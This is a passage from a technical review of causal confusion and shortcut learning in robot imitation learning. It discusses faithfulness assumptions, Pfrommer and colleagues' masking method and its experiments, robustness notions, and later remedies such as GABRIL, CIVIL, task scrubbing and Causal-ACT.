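De Haan and colleagues argue that faithfulness fails in imitation learning because the past can determine the current state exactly, as in their MountainCar test. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) illustrates the general problem with a chain X → Y → Z in which X determines Y exactly. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, even though Y directly causes Z.

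De Haan and colleagues consider such determinism very common in realistic tasks. Examples include a goal that stays fixed throughout a run and the frame of the car in the driver's view. They conclude that learners must use active interventions to find the causes. However, they still assume faithfulness in their own proof that a learner needs the correct graph to predict the expert under interventions.

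Randomising the starting states resolves this objection for the algorithm, which does not condition on the past and uses a step 1 state drawn by the experimenter. In the small example, the exact rule a = −s makes the action depend as strongly as possible on the starting state. A goal that is fixed within each run still varies between runs, so the test can detect its influence. The car's frame never varies, so the algorithm may hide it, but a constant image gives the policy no information.

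The objection still applies to the proof of Theorem 1, which assumes that the system is faithful before the intervention. This assumption requires the natural starting state to vary even when W is fixed. In many simulators, the random seed determines the starting state exactly, so the requirement fails for the reason that de Haan and colleagues give. It would be enough to assume that, under the chosen starting distribution, some state variable is dependent on both the feature and the action. This assumption is weaker, but it is almost the theorem's conclusion.

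Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, raises a different objection. Feedback controllers produce cancellation by design, so the usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, does not apply to them. A cruise control, for example, adjusts the engine so that hills barely affect the speed. In one of Kennaway's simulations, the controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it controlled and −0.999 with the outside disturbance, although the disturbance reached the controller only through that variable.

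An expert that keeps a pole upright is also a feedback controller. Choosing the starting state helps here too, because the expert has not yet canceled anything at step 1. It does not help with an expert like the pilot, whose rule cancels the state at every step.

### Limits of the guarantees

None of the results specifies how many demonstrations are enough, and the dial shows why a general number is hard to give. If the offset is uniform between 0 and 1.01, the cancellation is no longer exact, but D is only about 0.00003 when s is uniform. With 1,000 demonstrations, the chance variation in the estimate is more than ten times as large as D. Each time the upper end moves ten times closer to 1, D becomes about a hundred times smaller, so the required number of demonstrations has no upper limit.

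Theorem 1 guarantees at most pointwise consistency, which means that the method eventually succeeds on each system as the data grow. Zhang (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, distinguishes this from uniform consistency, which means that the method's worst error over all systems shrinks as the data grow. Only uniform consistency limits the worst-case error for a given amount of data.

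Near-cancellation may not be rare. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, studied linear systems with Gaussian noise. Exactly unfaithful systems have measure zero, but systems in which some real dependence falls below a small cut-off can fill a large volume, even with only ten variables, about two neighbours per variable and a cut-off of 0.01. Their calculation covers many more tests than the masking rule makes, so it does not give an error rate for the rule. Averin and colleagues consider the most fragile assumption in practice to be that decisions from finite data are correct.

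The theorems also do not limit the policy's loss in closed loop, where small errors can build up even if the policy has the right inputs. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, behaviour cloning with correctly chosen inputs reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a maze that took a simulated ant about 300 steps. It reached 71.2% with the ant in a larger maze of about 700 steps, and 30.8% with a simulated humanoid that needed more than 1,000 steps. The change of robot may explain part of the last drop, but it can't explain the first, because both of those mazes used the ant.

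Finally, the rule cannot remove a useless feature that reflects the starting state. In the small example, even with unlimited data, it would keep a gauge that always shows twice the state and that the expert never reads, like the second display described earlier. A cloned policy could then learn to output minus half the gauge reading, which matches every demonstration and also works in closed loop while the gauge is accurate. If the gauge jams at 2, the expert is unaffected, but the policy outputs −1 at every step, so the state falls by 0.1 each time and continues past zero.

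## How well did the method work, and what does it say about the robustness of learned controllers?

In both simulated tasks, Pfrommer and colleagues found that a cloned policy performed much better with their mask than without it. They report the results only as curves of the policies' loss during training, without exact figures for the improvement.

### The two tasks

In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart sideways to keep a one-metre pole upright. A run lasts 100 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the force can range from −25 to 25. A square in the top-left corner of each 64 × 64 image shows the previous force as a colour between green and red. Pfrommer and colleagues trained the β-VAE, the network that turns images into three features, on 5,000 runs with random actions. They then collected 1,000 expert demonstrations.

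In Reacher, the policy applies a torque to each of two joints to bring the tip of an arm to a black target dot. The horizontal and vertical positions of a red dot in the corner show the last torque applied to each joint. This task used 2,000 random runs and 2,000 demonstrations of 200 steps each. An image has only six independent factors (two joint angles and the coordinates of both dots), but a β-VAE with 12 features separated them better.

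The expert in both tasks was an optimal-control program. Pfrommer and colleagues cloned it in three ways, with five training runs for each:

- plain cloning from the original images;
- cloning from images that the β-VAE had rebuilt without the masked features;
- cloning from the original images with a white square pasted over the corner.

On CartPole, the mask hid only the feature that tracked the colour of the square. On both tasks, the masked policy clearly beat plain cloning and approached the performance of the policy with the white square. A gap remained on Reacher, which Pfrommer and colleagues attribute to imperfect disentanglement. They don't show the mask for Reacher, so it is hard to tell whether traces of the red dot survived or the β-VAE blurred the arm and the target.

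### What the experiments leave open

Only the masked policy received images rebuilt by the β-VAE. A policy trained on rebuilt images with nothing hidden would have separated the effect of the mask from that of the β-VAE. The mask probably explains most of the gain on CartPole, because the β-VAE still reproduces the colour of the square when nothing is hidden. Pfrommer and colleagues also did not test any rival method, such as the reward-guided search of de Haan and colleagues.

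The experiments also did not compare masks computed with and without the intervention. At the first step, the simulator coloured the square according to a random force, so its colour was independent of the starting state whether or not the experimenter chose that state. The experiments therefore show that the mask helps, but not that choosing the starting state improves the mask.

On real equipment, a display's first reading may already depend on the starting state. For example, a motor that holds an arm up against gravity before a run applies a torque that depends on the joint angles. If a display shows that torque at step 1, the rule keeps the display.

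Hiding the square also has a drawback that the theorems do not cover. The policy sees two successive images, but the simulator computes each new position from the previous velocity, so the images only reveal the velocity one step ago. To work out the current velocity, the policy also needs the last force, which at full strength changes the cart's velocity by more than a metre per second in one step. The expert already knows the velocity, but the copy could have used the square to work it out. Both policies without the square still beat plain cloning, so the misleading cue evidently did more harm than the missing information.

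### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" can mean that a controller keeps working when misleading features no longer match the expert's actions, that no small change to its input alters its output much, or that the system it controls stays stable and safe.

These properties don't always occur together, even in the small example, where s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.1a(t). With the copying rule, 0.9 times the indicator, a small input error produces an even smaller output error, but the system never starts moving. The rule a = −21s uses only the right feature, but it multiplies the state by −1.1 at every step, so the state swings further and further from zero.

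The 2023 paper concerns misleading features, and its experiments cover only the distribution shift that a policy's own actions cause. The test runs used the same kind of scene as the demonstrations. If the background changed, the encoder might encode the pole's angle incorrectly, and the mask would not help.

Pfrommer and Sojoudi have studied small, worst-case input changes separately, mainly for classifiers. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023), they and their co-authors prove a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the classifier's decision. The proof uses a convex function, which never falls below its tangent. If a positive score means "spam", the score cannot reach zero until the input has moved at least the score divided by the tangent's steepest slope. A score of 2 and a slope of 4 give a radius of 0.5. The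 guarantee covers only one class, which suits a spam filter because spammers only want spam to be classified as legitimate.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023), by Pfrommer, Brendon Anderson and Sojoudi, projects the input onto a few directions that capture most of the variation in the data, then classifies many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. The projection removes any disturbance perpendicular to those directions.

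The masked policy has no such certificate. A small change to the pixels around the pole can still shift the features that the mask keeps, and the paper gives no bound on how much this could change the action. A proof of stability would also have to account for how the cart and pole respond to the policy's errors.

### Shortcuts in current robot policies

Larger models and datasets have not stopped policies from relying on misleading features, a problem robotics researchers now often call shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many sources. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

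Xing and colleagues blame the way such collections combine separate datasets, each with its own scenes and tasks. Suppose two datasets share no camera viewpoints or tasks, and viewpoint and task vary independently within each. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. In this case it equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies (a measure of variety, in bits) of the viewpoints and tasks in the two datasets. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the normalised mutual information is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and it falls to 1/3.

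They also tested a real robot arm controlled by π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. They fine-tuned the model on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded only 20% of the time and scored 0.6 on a human-rated scale of shortcut use. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to zero.

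This remedy resembles randomising the starting state. A viewpoint stays fixed throughout a run, so randomising it independently of the task removes the correlation from the whole run, and plain cloning can then work. But in the brake light example, the driver's actions restore the correlation one step later, so Pfrommer and colleagues also need a mask.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar swap in simulation on several models, with three training runs per model and 40 trials for each pairing of task and viewpoint. When the viewpoints differed most, π0 attempted the task that matched the camera instead of the instruction in 99% of the swapped trials, and it never succeeded. Its successor, π0.5, attempted the camera's task in every swapped trial. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took this shortcut but succeeded in only 10% of the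 swapped trials, so avoiding the shortcut is not enough for success.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to identify the task from the image features while training the visual part of the model to make this difficult. It eliminated the shortcut in π0 and raised success to 48%. It worked less reliably on π0.5, where the policy from one of the three training runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. A classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features, so scrubbing, unlike a mask, leaves the cue in place but makes the policy rely more on the instruction.

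In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same failure on a physical robot. When they swapped the pairings of target colour and viewpoint seen in training, their model performed the wrong task in 47.2% of trials and the right one in 29.7%. They then trained the model to predict features of the near future that stay the same when the viewpoint, background or image quality changes. The shortcut disappeared and success rose to 80.2%. A version that used features of the present instead did about as well (83.3%), so the gain on this test came from the stable features, not from looking ahead.

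The swap tests show that these models can learn shortcuts, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, because the experimenters deliberately tied each task to a visual cue. The spoon test is better evidence on that point because its correlation came from an existing data collection.

### Where newer remedies get their causal information

Recorded actions alone are often not enough to tell the expert's rule from a shortcut. Pfrommer and colleagues get the missing information by choosing the starting states, while some newer methods get it from the human demonstrator.

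In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) use an eye tracker to record where the expert looks. During training, they penalise the network for differences between the parts of the image that most activate it and the parts the expert looked at. They trained eight policies per game on 15 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. GABRIL scored 27.1% higher than plain cloning on average, compared with 11.3% for the object-dropping method of Park and colleagues. On the unmodified games, both methods beat plain cloning by 13.0%.

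Using gaze data requires no list of state variables and no control over the starting state, but gaze is an imperfect guide to causes because a driver may glance at the brake light without reacting to it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that their method does not address the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its own recent actions. Gaze data can exclude a printed digit, which occupies one place on the screen, but not the movement of relevant objects, from which a policy can infer its last action.

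In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ask the teacher for more explicit guidance. The teacher attaches markers to the relevant objects and describes the task aloud, for example by saying "pick up the cup". The system blanks out everything in the image except the objects the teacher indicated, and learns features from what remains. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full image, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone. In one simulated task, the robot had seen a block only on the left and right of a table, but CIVIL picked it up from the middle more reliably than the rival methods.

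This guidance can identify a relevant object even if its position never varied in the demonstrations, whereas Pfrommer and colleagues' test needs variation. But the guidance relies on the teacher knowing what matters, and a box around an object can also contain nuisance features.

Causal-ACT, the method in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, intervenes on the policy itself. It searches for the mask that yields the most reward, as de Haan and colleagues did, but does not require disentangled features. The paper proves that the expert's action remains a well-defined function of its causes even if the features influence one another, but this does not guarantee that the search will find those causes.

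In the test, one simulated arm had to pass a cube to another. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration, and the experimenters then removed them. ACT is the policy without the causal search. Each success rate is an average over three training runs with 50 trials each.

| Policy | Success after removal |
|---|---|
| ACT | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT, mask chosen by reward | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 0.48 |
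| Causal-ACT, nothing hidden | 0.02 |
| ACT, demonstrations with one to six extra cubes | 0.91 |

Even a random mask doubled the success rate of ACT, so part of the gain does not depend on finding the right features. Varying the number, colour and position of the extra cubes in the demonstrations worked better still, but it requires knowing in advance what to vary. Causal-ACT works without that knowledge but requires trial runs and a reward.

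### How later researchers treat the 2023 method

Shao and colleagues group the method with the work of de Haan, Wen, Spencer and their colleagues on causal confusion. They argue that their framework for hidden confounders can represent such cases. In the braking example, the hidden common cause of the braking and the light would be the hazard that makes the driver brake. But they stress that the practical problem is different, because work on causal confusion assumes that the observations already contain the confounder.

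The experiments on GABRIL, CIVIL, Causal-ACT, task scrubbing and the method of Kim and colleagues do not compare them with the 2023 method. Adding it would often have required new data, since it needs the true starting states and demonstrations that begin all over the state space. The cube task comes closest to meeting these requirements, because its simulator provides the true state and randomizes the cube's starting position. But the six extra cubes never vary in the demonstrations, so a β-VAE would be unlikely to learn a feature for them that the mask could hide.
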